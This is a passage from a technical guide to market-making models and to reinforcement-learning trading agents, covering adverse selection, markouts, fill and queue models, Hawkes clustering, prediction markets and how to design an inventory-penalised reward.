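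An agent trained for profit in such a market should learn to trade small amounts and conceal what it knows, even if no one asks it to. This is not manipulation in Kyle's model, because the agent's orders always push the price towards the true value, though less far than they could.

### Putting information into the inventory models

Later work gives the market maker both problems at once, an unwanted position and customers who know more.

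The simplest way to model better-informed counterparties is to assume that every fill moves the price against the market maker by a fixed amount ξ. Guéant and colleagues found that the best response is to place each quote about ξ/2 further from the mid-price. The price falls by ξ after the market maker buys and recovers only after it sells, so a round trip costs ξ, which the two quotes share. The shift per unit of inventory also grows by a factor of exp(kξ/4), because wider quotes make it harder to unload a position. In the inventory example with A = 140, a ξ of 0.20 widens the total spread from 1.34 to about 1.55 and increases the shift per unit from 0.052 to 0.056.

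A fixed ξ applies equally at all times, but a market maker can often anticipate adverse price moves. In *Enhancing Trading Strategies with Order Book Signals*, Cartea, Donnelly and Jaimungal found in Nasdaq data that the imbalance between the volumes of buy and sell orders waiting in the book helps predict whether the next market order will be a buy or a sell, and how the price will change just after it.

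Cartea, Jaimungal and Ricci, in *Algorithmic Trading, Stochastic Control, and Mutually-Exciting Processes*, built such a signal into the market maker's problem. In their model, some market buy orders temporarily raise the drift of the mid-price, and some market sell orders temporarily lower it. The market maker maximises expected wealth minus the squared inventory penalty φ from the previous section. Its best quotes have separate parts for the fill curve, inventory and the expected price change. When the drift is upward, the market maker moves its selling quote away from the mid-price, to avoid selling too cheaply, and moves its buying quote closer, to profit from the rise.

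Each quote includes the price change expected if a customer trades at that quote, as in Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning. Even when the drift is zero, the market maker asks a little more because a purchase might be influential. In the simulations of Cartea and colleagues, 70% of market orders are influential, each influential order raises or lowers the drift by 0.04 on average, and the drift fades at a rate of 2. A purchase therefore directly raises the expected price by 0.7 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.014. The ordinary margin in that market is at most 0.02 a side, so a market maker that left out this correction would lose most of its margin.

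Each simulation covered five minutes of market time and was repeated 5,000 times. One market maker used the correct drift, and another knew everything else about the market but assumed the drift was always zero. Both paid about one cent per share to close their final positions.

| Inventory penalty φ | Mean profit (standard deviation), using the drift | Mean profit (standard deviation), assuming no drift |
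|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 14.09 (6.98) | −3.81 (2.83) |
| 0.00002 | 13.52 (5.44) | −1.57 (2.07) |
| 0.00004 | 12.49 (4.28) | 0.24 (1.48) |

A higher position penalty lowers the profit of the market maker that uses the signal, as reducing risk usually does. But it raises the profit of the market maker that ignores the signal, because it pushes that market maker's quotes further out, where better-informed traders find them harder to exploit. If a designer raises the penalty and the agent's average profit goes up, adverse selection is a likely reason, and the penalty is making up for information that the agent lacks or does not use.

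The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The market maker with the signal knew the true parameters of a market that the researchers had built from the same equations. Exact knowledge was not essential, since a third market maker that wrongly treated every order as influential still made 12.77 at the lowest penalty. But *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) objects that this kind of model represents adverse selection only through the signal and does not model fills properly. Simulations that draw prices and market orders independently make signal-based market making look better than it is.

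### The cost of being filled

Adverse selection can arise even when nobody has secret information. Suppose a market maker has an order to buy at the best price. If the price is about to fall, sellers trade through the order and always fill it. If the price is about to rise, sellers fill it perhaps half the time. When rises and falls are equally likely, two-thirds of the fills come just before a fall. *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* (2024) models fills this way and reports that short-term signals significantly predict the next price move, but that much of the loss from these badly timed fills remains even when the market maker uses them. Similarly, in the live trading experiments in *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025), orders that were likely to get filled rarely earned a good return afterwards.

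The usual measure is the markout, the gain or loss on a fill against the mid-price a fixed time later. Cheridito and Weiss use 30 seconds. In their simulated market with stable prices, a fill at the best price has an expected markout of about half a tick, a tick being the smallest allowed price step. When they added traders who follow price signals, an algorithm that placed larger orders got worse markouts. An algorithm that also placed orders at the second-best prices was better protected.

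Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, turn markouts into quotes for a dealer that can offer different prices to different groups of clients. For each group and trade size, the dealer estimates a function ζ(δ), the amount by which the price moves against it after a fill at distance δ. The function may rise with δ. A client who accepts a poor price is rare, but that client may well know something or have spotted an out-of-date quote. If the dealer holds q units and buys one more, its immediate gain is

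*δ − (q + 1)·ζ(δ)*.

The price move affects the whole position, not just the new unit. A dealer that holds five units and buys a sixth at 0.10 below the mid-price earns 0.10, but if the price then drops by 0.03, it loses 0.18 on the six units. The same purchase would have been profitable if the dealer had held no units beforehand.

The best correction to a quote has two parts. The first is the same for every client group and reflects how informed trading by all clients changes the value of holding a position. The second depends on the group. The two can move a quote in opposite directions, so the dealer usually has to compute the net effect. Barzykin and colleagues derive these corrections only for small information risks, and they leave the user to estimate ζ.

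Their model also covers a risk that the previous section left out. When a market maker lowers both quotes to reduce a long position, other traders can infer that it is long, sell first, and drive the price down while it still holds the asset. Where traders do this, an agent that shifts its quotes less than the inventory formula prescribes may have learned to hide its position.

### Where a trained agent fits in

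The classic models fix in advance who is informed and assume the market maker knows how common informed traders are. A trained agent has to infer this from its results. In the information example, if three traders in ten are informed but the agent quotes for two, it loses 0.10 per arriving trader. In the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), however, market makers tended to earn more as the informed share rose, because prices became easier to predict. They did badly when a small informed group caused sudden reversals that caught them with large positions. The finding does not contradict Glosten and Milgrom's theory, because these market makers do not set its zero-profit quotes, but it does show that the informed share alone is a poor measure of how difficult a market is.

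In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) make learning agents the uninformed market makers in a Glosten–Milgrom market, whereas Dou and colleagues (2023) make them the informed traders in a Kyle market. A real agent can play both roles at once, like the fast firms that protect their own quotes and trade against stale ones. *Implicit Numerical Scheme for the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Quasi-Variational Inequality* (2025) models a market maker that has a signal and can both post quotes and send market orders.

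An agent's private information matters to a reviewer because the agent can use it in ways that make trading more expensive for its rivals' customers, without posting a bad price itself. Suppose the asset is worth 101 and an agent finds out, while its rivals still bid 99.80 and ask 100.20. The agent withdraws its ask and bids 99.81, which is now the best price for sellers, and makes 1.19 on every unit it buys. Without the agent, the rivals would have gained an average of 0.48 per arriving trader from sellers, which would have offset an average loss of 0.48 to buyers. With the agent taking the sellers, the rivals are left with only the loss. If this happens often, they have to widen their quotes, and their customers get worse prices.

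## Checking the models' assumptions against the market the agent will trade in

The benchmark quotes are right only if the market behaves as the models assume, so a reviewer should test the assumptions before judging an agent against those quotes. The reviewer needs a record of every order that the agent, or a simple trial strategy, has placed in that market, including its time, price and size, the volume waiting ahead of it, whether it filled, and where the mid-price went afterwards. Published trades are not enough, because they leave out the orders that never filled.

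### Markouts

Markouts are the best place to start because they react to several faults at once. For a fill at price *p* and time *t*, and a horizon *h*, the markout is

*m(t + h) − p* for a purchase and *p − m(t + h)* for a sale,

where *m* is the mid-price. Suppose an agent always quotes 0.10 from the mid-price and gets four fills.

| Fill | Mid-price at the fill | Mid-price 30 seconds later | Markout |
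|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at 99.90 | 100.00 | 99.95 | +0.05 |
| Sells at 100.05 | 99.95 | 99.95 | +0.10 |
| Buys at 99.85 | 99.95 | 99.75 | −0.10 |
| Sells at 99.85 | 99.75 | 99.80 | +0.05 |

The average markout is 0.025. The agent earned 0.10 on each fill, and the price then moved against it by an average of 0.075. If fills were unrelated to later price moves, the average markout would approach 0.10 as the number of fills grew.

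Four fills are far too few to estimate the average markout reliably. In the simulated markets of Cheridito and Weiss, a single markout has a standard deviation of about one tick, so the average of 100 fills is uncertain by about 0.1 tick and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01. The uncertainty is larger when many fills happen close together, because they share the same price moves. Markouts over short horizons miss slow price moves and those over long horizons are noisier, so it is worth calculating them at several horizons, from a second to a day. Averages for each client group, hour and quote distance can reveal losses that the overall average hides.

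Cheridito and Weiss measured markouts in three markets. The first has only noise traders. The second adds tactical traders, who tend to buy when more volume is waiting on the buy side of the book and sell when more is waiting on the sell side. The third also has strategic traders, who follow a running average of the same signal and so push the price for longer. They used a fixed strategy that placed 2 or 20 lots, half on each side, at either the best or the second-best prices.

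| Average markout after 30 seconds, in ticks | Best prices, 2 lots | Best prices, 20 lots | Second-best prices, 2 lots | Second-best prices, 20 lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders only | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| With tactical traders | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| With tactical and strategic traders | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With 20 lots at the best prices, the half-tick the strategy earns on a typical fill has disappeared by the time strategic traders arrive. Nobody in these markets knows what the asset is worth, and the order book is the only source of information.

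The same simulations suggest that the standard remedy for inventory, trading to reduce a position, can cost money where order flow predicts the price. One strategy stayed at the best prices but offered more volume on the side that would reduce its position. With 20 lots, its average profit per lot was 4.26 among noise traders, compared with 3.84 for a strategy that ignored its position. Among all three kinds of trader, it lost 1.44 per lot, while the strategy that ignored its position made 0.73. Cheridito and Weiss think the first strategy rebalanced mostly during adverse price moves. It adjusted order sizes, not prices, so the result does not refute the inventory formulas.

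A good markout does not guarantee a good profit. Among noise traders, 20 lots at the second-best prices had twice the markout of 20 lots at the best prices but made only 1.48 per lot, because they filled less often. An agent that can move the mid-price can also improve its own markouts, a problem covered in the section on manipulation.

### Fills that come with a price move

In Avellaneda and Stoikov's model, customers arrive at random regardless of where the price is about to move, so the model leaves out the badly timed fills from the previous section. *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* measures how common these fills are in ten-year US Treasury futures, using a simulator that matched trial orders against the live market. In any given second, the price fell by a tick with probability 0.0173 and rose by a tick with the same probability. A buy order at the best price filled in 99%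 of the seconds when the price fell, but in only 1.8% of the other seconds. The other seconds are so much more common that they account for about half of all fills. The other half come with a one-tick fall, so the expected price change per fill is −0.48 ticks. The measured average was −0.45 ticks, which leaves 0.05 ticks of the half-tick that the order was supposed to earn.

A simpler test is to count how often the next price change after a fill goes against the new position. If fills and prices were independent, this would happen about half the time. *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* reports that it happened after 767 of 941 fills (82%) in S&P 500 futures, 66% in Nasdaq 100 futures, 83% in crude oil and 89% in ten-year Treasuries. These figures come from simulated fills of a very basic strategy on one day per contract, so they are a reason to run the count in other markets but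 can't replace it.

The paper then runs one market-making strategy through two simulators that use the same crude oil prices. In the first, which is the usual kind, the strategy's orders are always first in the queue and a price move never fills them. In the second, every adverse price move fills them, and other incoming orders fill them with probability 0.2. Over 330 two-minute runs, the strategy did reasonably well in the first simulator and much worse in the second, where 83% of fills were adverse, as in the crude oil count. But a probability of 0.2 does not suit every market. In Treasury futures, it produced only 17% adverse fills, compared with the measured 89%, and made the strategy look too profitable.

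Lalor and Swishchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making*, made the same comparison with an agent that learns. At each step it could post one unit at the best bid or the best ask, and its reward was profit minus a small inventory penalty. They trained it for 1,000 episodes and tested it on 200 more, both with and without adverse fills. In training, rewards were largely negative with adverse fills, while most episodes without them ended with a positive reward, apart from some very large losses. Both versions did better in testing, where the agent kept its position within one unit of zero, but with adverse fills the improvement was mainly smaller losses. The results are shown only as histograms, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

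Their paper is about prices with memory, but the parameters they chose make the simulated price an ordinary random walk without drift. The gap therefore comes from the fills, and it is probably too wide. Real prices stand still most of the time, but the simulated price has no ticks and changes at every step, and even the smallest fall fills a waiting buy order.

Ignoring adverse fills puts quotes too close to the mid-price. If the price moves against the market maker by ξ after each fill, Yang and Xu's single-period formula places each quote ξ further out. This assumes no position and no trend. Guéant and colleagues' correction for many periods is half as large. The four fills above have an average adverse move of 0.075, so the two corrections are 0.075 and about 0.04.

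### The fill curve and the queue

In the inventory models, the fill rate falls exponentially with distance from the mid-price. To test this, a reviewer can place small orders at several distances and plot the logarithm of the fill rate against distance. The points should lie on a straight line with slope −k.

If the line flattens further out, no single k fits, and the error depends on where the designer measured it. For example, the curve A/(1 + δ/2)³ initially falls as fast as an exponential with k = 1.5. On this curve, a risk-neutral market maker should quote 1.00 from the mid-price. The exponential formula gives 1/k, or 0.67, which is too close. Measured at a distance of 4, k would be 0.5 and the formula would give 2.00, which is too far. The estimate also goes out of date when rivals change their quotes, as learning rivals will.

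An order's chance of filling depends on queues as well as its distance from the mid-price, because orders at the same price wait in line. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, a version of *The Market Maker's Dilemma*. They placed 232,897 minimum-size orders at the best prices in Binance's main Bitcoin futures market over one week in February 2024. The spread in that market is almost always one tick, so the orders were practically the same distance from the mid-price. About 55% filled. The rate was as low as 30% when the order joined a long queue and the opposite queue was short, and above 90% in the reverse case.

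A model that assumes the market maker's orders are at the front of the queue overestimates A, the fill rate at the mid-price, and therefore how easily the market maker can get rid of a position. If the true A in the inventory example is 70 instead of 140, the exact quotes should shift by 0.073 per unit held, not 0.052. The formulas also move both quotes after every fill, ignoring that an order moved to a new price goes to the back of the queue there. An agent that adjusts its quotes less often than the benchmark may be doing so to keep its place in the queue.

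Many exchanges publish only the total volume at each price, which is not enough to track one order's place in the queue. Albers and colleagues therefore sent real orders. Those orders were tiny, so their fills are weak evidence of how large orders would fill.

### Orders that arrive in clusters

In the inventory models, orders arrive as a Poisson process, which means that an order is no more likely just after another one than at any other time. Real orders cluster, because traders split large orders into pieces and react to each other. A Hawkes process describes this by letting every order raise the arrival rate for a while:

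*λ(t) = μ + sum over past orders of J·exp(−r(t − tᵢ))*.

Here μ is the rate without clustering, tᵢ is the time of a past order, J is the jump in the rate that each order causes, and r is how fast the effect fades. Each order directly triggers n = J/r further orders on average, and those trigger more. If n is below 1, the average rate settles at μ/(1 − n). With μ = 1 per second, J = 1 and r = 2, each order directly triggers half an order on average, and the average rate is 2 per second. If J is zero, the process is Poisson.

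One test for clustering is to count the orders in many windows of equal length and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson process. For a Hawkes process it approaches 1/(1 − n)² in long windows, which is 4 in this example. Trading is usually busier at some times of day, which also raises the ratio, so the windows should come from similar hours.

Clustering is most dangerous when it is one-sided. After several customers sell in quick succession, more sales are likely, so the market maker can expect its position to keep growing. A formula with a constant arrival rate doesn't account for this and leaves the buying quote too high.

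Yang and Xu's experiments changed the number of orders along with their clustering, so the results don't show that clustering is harmless. When Yang and Xu turned on Hawkes arrivals and left every other setting alone, the average profit of each of their four agents rose by 40 to 45%. But they kept the base rate μ at 140, so clustering added extra orders. A fair test would lower μ to keep the average number of orders the same.

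### Volatility, jumps and the final sale

With constant volatility and no jumps, price changes over equal periods come from the same normal distribution. Large changes should not cluster, and only about one change in 16,000 should exceed four standard deviations. Both predictions are easy to check, and they are usually wrong for real markets.

When volatility is higher than the model assumes, the market maker shifts its quotes too little for the inventory it holds. In the inventory example, doubling σ doubles the exact shift per unit, from 0.052 to 0.103, but widens the total spread only from 1.34 to 1.39. When volatility is lower than assumed, the market maker gives up profit to avoid a risk that is smaller than the model implies.

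Jumps do the most harm to large positions, even if the model has the right overall variance. Suppose the final price in the inventory example has its usual variance of 4, but all of it comes from a 4% chance of a jump of 10, up or down. A trader who holds one unit until the end should deduct 0.21 from its value, almost the same as the 0.20 for normal price changes. For five units, the right deduction is 13.7 instead of 5.0. The squared inventory penalty also understates this risk, since it accounts for price risk only through variance. A position limit helps because adjusting quotes cannot get rid of a position during a jump.

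In the inventory models, the market maker also closes its final position at the mid-price. A designer can test this assumption by matching positions the agent might hold against recorded order books, including some from the worst days, and calculating what closing them would have cost. If closing q units costs C(q), the designer can correct Guéant and colleagues' equations by setting v_q at time T to exp(−k·C(q)) instead of 1. With a closing cost of 0.10 per unit, a market maker that is long near the end should then place both quotes 0.10 lower. Without the correction, it holds positions for too long.

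### What the informed traders know

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the proportion of informed traders is constant and the market maker knows it. In the information example, 60% of trades go in the direction of the asset's final value, so a reviewer can calculate that the informed proportion is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20%. Stocks have no final value, so the reviewer has to use a later mid-price instead.

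The informed share may differ between hours and in the minutes around news, so it helps to estimate it separately for each. Suppose it is 0.1 in half of all hours and 0.3 in the other half. A market maker that quotes for the average of 0.2 gains 0.10 per trader in the low-share hours and loses 0.10 per trader in the high-share hours, so it breaks even if equal numbers trade with it in both. But rivals can undercut its wide quotes in the low-share hours, leaving it to trade mainly when it loses money.

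The market maker also knows which values are possible. If the assumed range is too narrow, the quotes will be too narrow. For example, if the asset is worth 97 or 103 instead of the assumed 99 or 101, the break-even half-spread is three times as large, at 0.60. Comparing the assumed range with the price moves that followed past announcements gives a rough check.

Each trader in the model trades once, so every order is separate evidence about the asset's value. A real trader may split one purchase into six orders. If that trader is as likely to be informed as anyone else, the six orders together count as one piece of evidence, and the asset's expected value is 100.20. A market maker that treats them as orders from six different customers arrives at 100.84 and moves its quotes much too far. Long runs of purchases or sales can be a sign of order splitting, and a dealer that knows its clients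 can check whether one client placed them all.

Information about upcoming orders can also be useful, as well as knowledge of the asset's value. Suppose a trader learns that a pension fund is about to buy heavily for an hour. The trader buys from the market maker at 100.10, the fund's purchases lift the mid-price to 100.40, and the trader sells to the fund. By evening the mid-price is back at 100.00. The market maker's markout on its sale is −0.30 after an hour and +0.10 at the end of the day.

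Losses that fade suggest that the market maker's counterparties knew about upcoming orders, while losses that last suggest that they knew about the asset's value. If a fund is buying and the market maker treats the purchase as news about value, it will keep its quotes too high after the fund has finished. But an agent that has to close its positions within the hour still takes the short-term loss, so the relevant horizon for measuring losses is the time the agent normally holds a position.

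### Contracts that settle at 0 or 1

Prediction markets fit the assumptions of both kinds of model poorly. A typical contract pays 1 if an event happens by a certain date and 0 otherwise, so its price is roughly the market's probability of the event. Once the outcome is known, the price jumps to 0 or 1. A market maker holding five contracts bought at 0.55 loses 2.75 if the price falls to 0, and it can no longer sell them gradually because nobody will buy worthless contracts.

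Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, adapt the inventory model to these contracts. Their price p stays between 0 and 1. It moves most when the outcome is uncertain, and its volatility increases towards settlement. In addition to a running penalty for price risk, the market maker faces a charge for any position q still open at the end:

*g·q²·p(1 − p)*,

where g sets the size of the charge and p(1 − p) is the variance of a payoff that equals 1 with probability p. The reservation price just before settlement is then p − 2gq·p(1 − p). With g = 0.05, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 0.1, a market maker holding five contracts values them at 0.375 each when p is 0.50 and at 0.926 when p is 0.95. Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula would bring the reservation price back to p at the end, when the danger is greatest. In Feil and Nendel's simulation, their strategy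 greatly reduced risk and gave up only a little expected profit, compared with one that ignored inventory.

These models still assume that fills are independent of price changes, which is a serious omission where some customers watch the event live. With an even chance of either outcome and one trader in five informed, Glosten and Milgrom's model gives a bid of 0.40 and an ask of 0.60. If a goal decides a match and spectators trade before the market maker hears of it, nearly everyone who trades in those seconds is informed. An estimate of the informed share from earlier in the match is then useless, and the market maker may have no quote that breaks even.

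Agents trained on real data from such markets often stop quoting. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained several on recorded orders from 417 markets at Polymarket, a large prediction exchange. The software Lejmi used came with a standard market-making agent, which chose not to trade 61% to 98% of the time in its developers' tests. When Lejmi removed that option, the agent quoted so far from the best prices that none of its quotes filled. Lejmi's redesigned agents quoted more and lost less, but none made a reliable profit on markets outside the training data. Lejmi blames the reward for much of the inactivity, though the markets may also have offered little profit to a market maker without special information. Markouts for a few fixed quotes on the same data would help separate the two explanations.

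Settlement gives every fill a true final value, which share markets lack. But all fills in one contract share one outcome. With contracts priced near 0.50, even 417 separate outcomes leave the average with a standard error of about 0.024, more than twice a half-spread of 0.01. Markouts against the mid-price are less noisy, so they are still needed.

Some traders can also influence the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses a contract whose payoff depends on a price in another market, where a manipulator can pay to push that price. The contract is worth more to the manipulator than to anyone else, although the manipulator has no private knowledge of the underlying asset. In this model, the market maker sells to the manipulator without charging for the risk and does not lose. Other customers who bought the contract bear the loss, so the market maker's markouts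 would not reveal the manipulation.

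## Writing the reward: profit, position penalties and worst-case training

Once the assumptions hold up, the natural reward to start with is the change in account value at each step. Most designers then add terms that guide what the agent learns, usually towards keeping its position small, a practice called reward shaping. Some of these terms change which policy earns the most reward, while others only help the agent find that policy sooner.

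### Seven rewards on one price path

Let *S* be the spread earned in a step and *R* the revaluation, which is the inventory *q* times the change in mid-price. Suppose an agent holds five units and makes no trades while the mid-price rises by 0.5 in one step and falls back in the next. *S* is zero in both steps, *R* is +2.5 and then −2.5, and the account returns to its starting value.

| Reward | Formula | Price rises | Price falls | Total |
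|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw profit | S + R | +2.50 | −2.50 | 0 |
| Quadratic penalty | S + R − 0.01q² | +2.25 | −2.75 | −0.50 |
| Linear penalty | S + R − 0.05·\|q\| | +2.25 | −2.75 | −0.50 |
| Symmetric damping of one half | S + 0.5R | +1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Asymmetric damping of one half | S + R − 0.5·max(0, R) | +1.25 | −2.50 | −1.25 |
| Spread only | S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on squared revaluation | S + R − 0.04R² | +2.25 | −2.75 | −0.50 |

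Rewarding raw profit gives the agent no reason to avoid holding a position. If price moves are unpredictable, the position's gains and losses average out. If prices tend to rise, the agent learns to buy and hold. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on raw profit in a simulated market where investors trade with whichever dealer offers the best price. Under a strong upward trend, the agent built the largest position it could, as fast as it could. Under an equally strong downward trend, it was short 16 units on average. Even under an upward trend a hundred times weaker, it held 11 units on average.

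The quadratic and linear penalties both apply whenever the agent holds a position, whether or not the price moves. They are equal at five units. At one unit, the quadratic penalty is 0.01 per step and the linear penalty is 0.05, while at ten units they are 1.00 and 0.50. The quadratic penalty therefore gives the agent little incentive to reduce a small position and a strong incentive to reduce a large one, whereas the linear penalty gives it the same incentive to shed every unit.

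Symmetric damping shrinks gains and losses equally, so it adds no penalty for risk when prices are unpredictable. It also understates losses to informed traders, because those losses come from revaluation. Suppose a fill earns 0.10 in spread and the price then moves 0.15 against the agent. The trade lost 0.05, but its reward is +0.025 with damping of one half and +0.10 if only the spread counts. In the single-period formula from the previous section, a market maker facing an adverse move of ξ should add ξ to its distance from the mid-price. An agent with half-damped revaluation adds only ξ/2, and one rewarded only for the spread adds nothing.

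Asymmetric damping reduces gains but leaves losses intact, so the reward still includes the full loss from adverse selection. When the price follows a random walk, this amounts on average to a linear inventory penalty. The average penalty per step is about 0.4 times the product of the damping factor, the size of the position and the standard deviation of one price move. It rises with volatility, which is sensible, but it also depends on how often the program calculates the reward. If the whole path above were a single step, *R* and the penalty would both be zero. In the inventory example with 200 steps, a damping factor of one half gives a total penalty of about 5.6 for holding one unit throughout, whereas the penalty equivalent to the owner's risk aversion is 0.2. With 800 steps the damping penalty would double, so a damping factor that works in one simulator can be far too strong in another.

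The last row penalises large revaluations of either sign. On average, the penalty is proportional to the squared position times the variance of the price move, so it acts like a quadratic penalty that adjusts automatically to volatility. Ganesh and colleagues tested this version and two others. One adds 30% to every revaluation loss, which would turn −2.50 into −3.25. The other subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of revaluation over the last ten steps. The standard-deviation penalty has two drawbacks. It continues for several steps after the agent has closed its position, and it is zero for a position that gains the same amount at every step.

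Another option is to count profit only when the agent realises it by trading. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) uses this reward and adds a penalty for high inventory and low cash to the loss function, which training minimises. The agent with the penalty earned more than the one without it. But the agent without it repeatedly earned exactly zero, so the comparison may show only that one agent learned to trade and the other did not. Rewarding only realised profit also lets an agent postpone a loss by holding on to the losing position.

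### Terms that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of shaping that cannot change the best policy. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds

*ρ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)*

to each step's reward, where ρ is the discount factor. Without discounting, ρ is 1. Every intermediate value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the added terms telescope to Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the final potential is always zero, every policy from the same starting state receives the same constant, and their ranking stays as it was. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this zero as the one condition that episodes of limited length add.

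Marking to market is a shaping term of this kind. Suppose an agent buys five units at 99.90 when the mid-price is 100.00. The mid-price rises by 0.5 and falls back, and the agent sells at 100.10. If the reward is the cash flow, the agent receives −499.50, 0, 0 and +500.50. If the designer adds the change in the position's value, with Φ equal to *q* times the mid-price, the rewards become +0.50, +2.50, −2.50 and +0.50. Both sequences add up to 1.00, but the second rewards the good purchase immediately, while the first gives the agent no sign that it was good until three steps later. Cheridito and Weiss mark positions to market at every step for this reason.

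The guarantee concerns the best policy, which a limited training run may not reach. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps on a path that returns to its starting point can still carry positive shaping rewards. But the agent cannot gain by repeating the loop.

Inventory penalties change the best policy because they do not telescope. Holding five units for ten steps incurs ten times the penalty of holding them for one, so the total depends on how long the agent holds the position. A designer could make a quadratic penalty telescope by subtracting 0.25 from the reward when the agent acquires five units and adding it back when the agent sells them, but the agent would then have no lasting reason to hold less. Asymmetric damping also changes the best policy, because it reduces the reward for every gain and never adds the reduction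 back.

Discounting complicates this. Suppose the reward is the cash flow and the discount factor is 0.999 per step. An agent that sells five units short at 100 receives 500 now. If it buys them back at the same price 200 steps later, the 500 it pays counts as only 409, so it gains 91 in discounted reward from a trade that made no profit. Potential-based shaping with the same discount factor preserves the incentives of the original reward, so it would preserve this one too. Rewarding the plain change in account value removes the incentive, because the account value doesn't change if the price stays at 100. In a discounted problem, marking to market and cash flow are therefore different objectives, and marking to market is better.

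A discounted reward gives more weight to early gains than to later losses. With a discount factor of 0.97, a gain of 2.50 followed by an equal loss a hundred steps later has a net value of +2.38. If prices respond to the agent's orders, this makes a temporary price rise valuable to the agent.

### Closing the last position

An agent that can value its final position at the mid-price never pays to close it. Cheridito and Weiss make the agent close any remaining position with a market order and count the actual proceeds or cost. They also tried a looser rule that let the agent keep up to half its maximum order volume, valued at the mid-price. Under this rule, average profit per lot rose by 0.3 to 0.6 ticks in all six test settings, while the standard deviation hardly changed. The agents had avoided part of the closing cost, so anyone comparing profits between studies needs to know which rule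 applied.

*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* values the position at every step using prices at which the market maker could trade. If the best buyer bids 99.90, five units are worth 499.50, not the 500.00 they would be worth at a price of 100.00, so the agent bears the cost of selling them as soon as it buys them. The reward also includes a running inventory penalty. At the last step, a quadratic penalty on the remaining position replaces it.

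A position penalty works better when it applies at every step than when it applies only at the end. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained agents in Avellaneda and Stoikov's market with the parameters of the inventory example. One agent was penalized only at the end, by the square of its final position. It ended with small positions and averaged a profit of 61.3, with a standard deviation of 8.5. Another agent was penalized by 0.01 times the squared position at every step. It averaged a higher profit, 63.4, with a lower standard deviation, 6.8. The first agent could carry large positions for most of the period and then had to unload them quickly.

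### How trained agents respond

The damped rewards come from Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, an early study that used real order books. They reconstructed trading in ten European shares from January to August 2010. At each event in the book, the agent chose one of nine pairs of quotes or closed its position by market order. It trained on about 120 days of data and then traded on 40 later days. It learned with SARSA, a method related to Q-learning that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

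With raw profit as the reward, results varied widely from day to day. Asymmetric damping of 0.6 reduced the standard deviation of daily profit in all ten shares, often by more than four-fifths. It raised average profit in five shares and lowered it in the other five. Symmetric damping of the same strength increased the standard deviation in nine of the ten, as expected of a reward that understates losses on a position. For HSBC, average daily profit in tens of thousands of market spreads was −12.5 (standard deviation 155) with raw profit, −11.8 (214) with symmetric damping and 13.9 (11) with asymmetric damping.

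In HSBC shares, the agent switched from large, one-sided positions to small ones at a damping factor of about 0.1. The final version of the agent, which also observed more of the market, may have limited its positions too much in some shares. Its average position in UniCredit was one share. Since its orders were for 1,000 shares, it must have held nothing almost all the time, and it made little money.

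Too strong a penalty usually keeps the agent from trading. Ganesh and colleagues chose their penalty weights by trial and error, because with larger weights the agent quoted so wide that nobody traded with it. Within the range they chose, all three of their penalties reduced the average size of the position and the variability of its revaluation. Lejmi also attributes the standard prediction-market agent's inactivity to the penalty, which is smallest when the agent holds no inventory. The easiest way to hold none is never to trade. Lejmi's redesigned agents have a position cap and a loss limit outside the reward, so they gain nothing by being inactive. Lejmi also changed their observations and available quotes, so we don't know how much effect the cap had on its own.

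An agent can also learn to stop trading before it learns to trade well. An untrained agent trades badly and loses money, so the quickest way for it to improve is to stop. Cheridito and Weiss address this problem without changing the reward by starting training from a policy that rarely leaves its volume unused.

Their experiments also give the clearest figures for how much profit an agent gives up to reduce risk. The agent traded for ten simulated minutes, making a decision every 30 seconds. It could place up to 2 or 20 lots at a time, and the penalty was 0.01 ticks per lot per decision. The penalty for holding one lot for the full ten minutes was therefore 0.2 ticks, less than the half-tick that a fill at the best price usually earns. The table gives profit per lot in ticks over 10,000 test runs.

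| Market and maximum lots | Mean (standard deviation), no penalty | Mean (standard deviation), with penalty | Mean given up | Reduction in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders, 2 | 7.95 (8.20) | 6.03 (2.81) | 24% | 66% |
| Noise traders, 20 | 5.35 (2.39) | 4.66 (1.41) | 13% | 41% |
| With tactical traders, 2 | 9.55 (3.05) | 9.11 (2.20) | 5% | 28% |
| With tactical traders, 20 | 5.72 (1.28) | 5.68 (1.03) | 1% | 20% |
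| With tactical and strategic traders, 2 | 9.05 (3.55) | 8.55 (2.40) | 6% | 32% |
| With tactical and strategic traders, 20 | 5.16 (1.35) | 4.99 (1.07) | 3% | 21% |

The same penalty reduced profit by a quarter in one market and by almost nothing in another. Where order flow predicted prices, the agent already held less risk without a penalty, so the penalty had less risk to remove. Cheridito and Weiss suggest a penalty that varies with the state of the market.

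### Training against a hostile market

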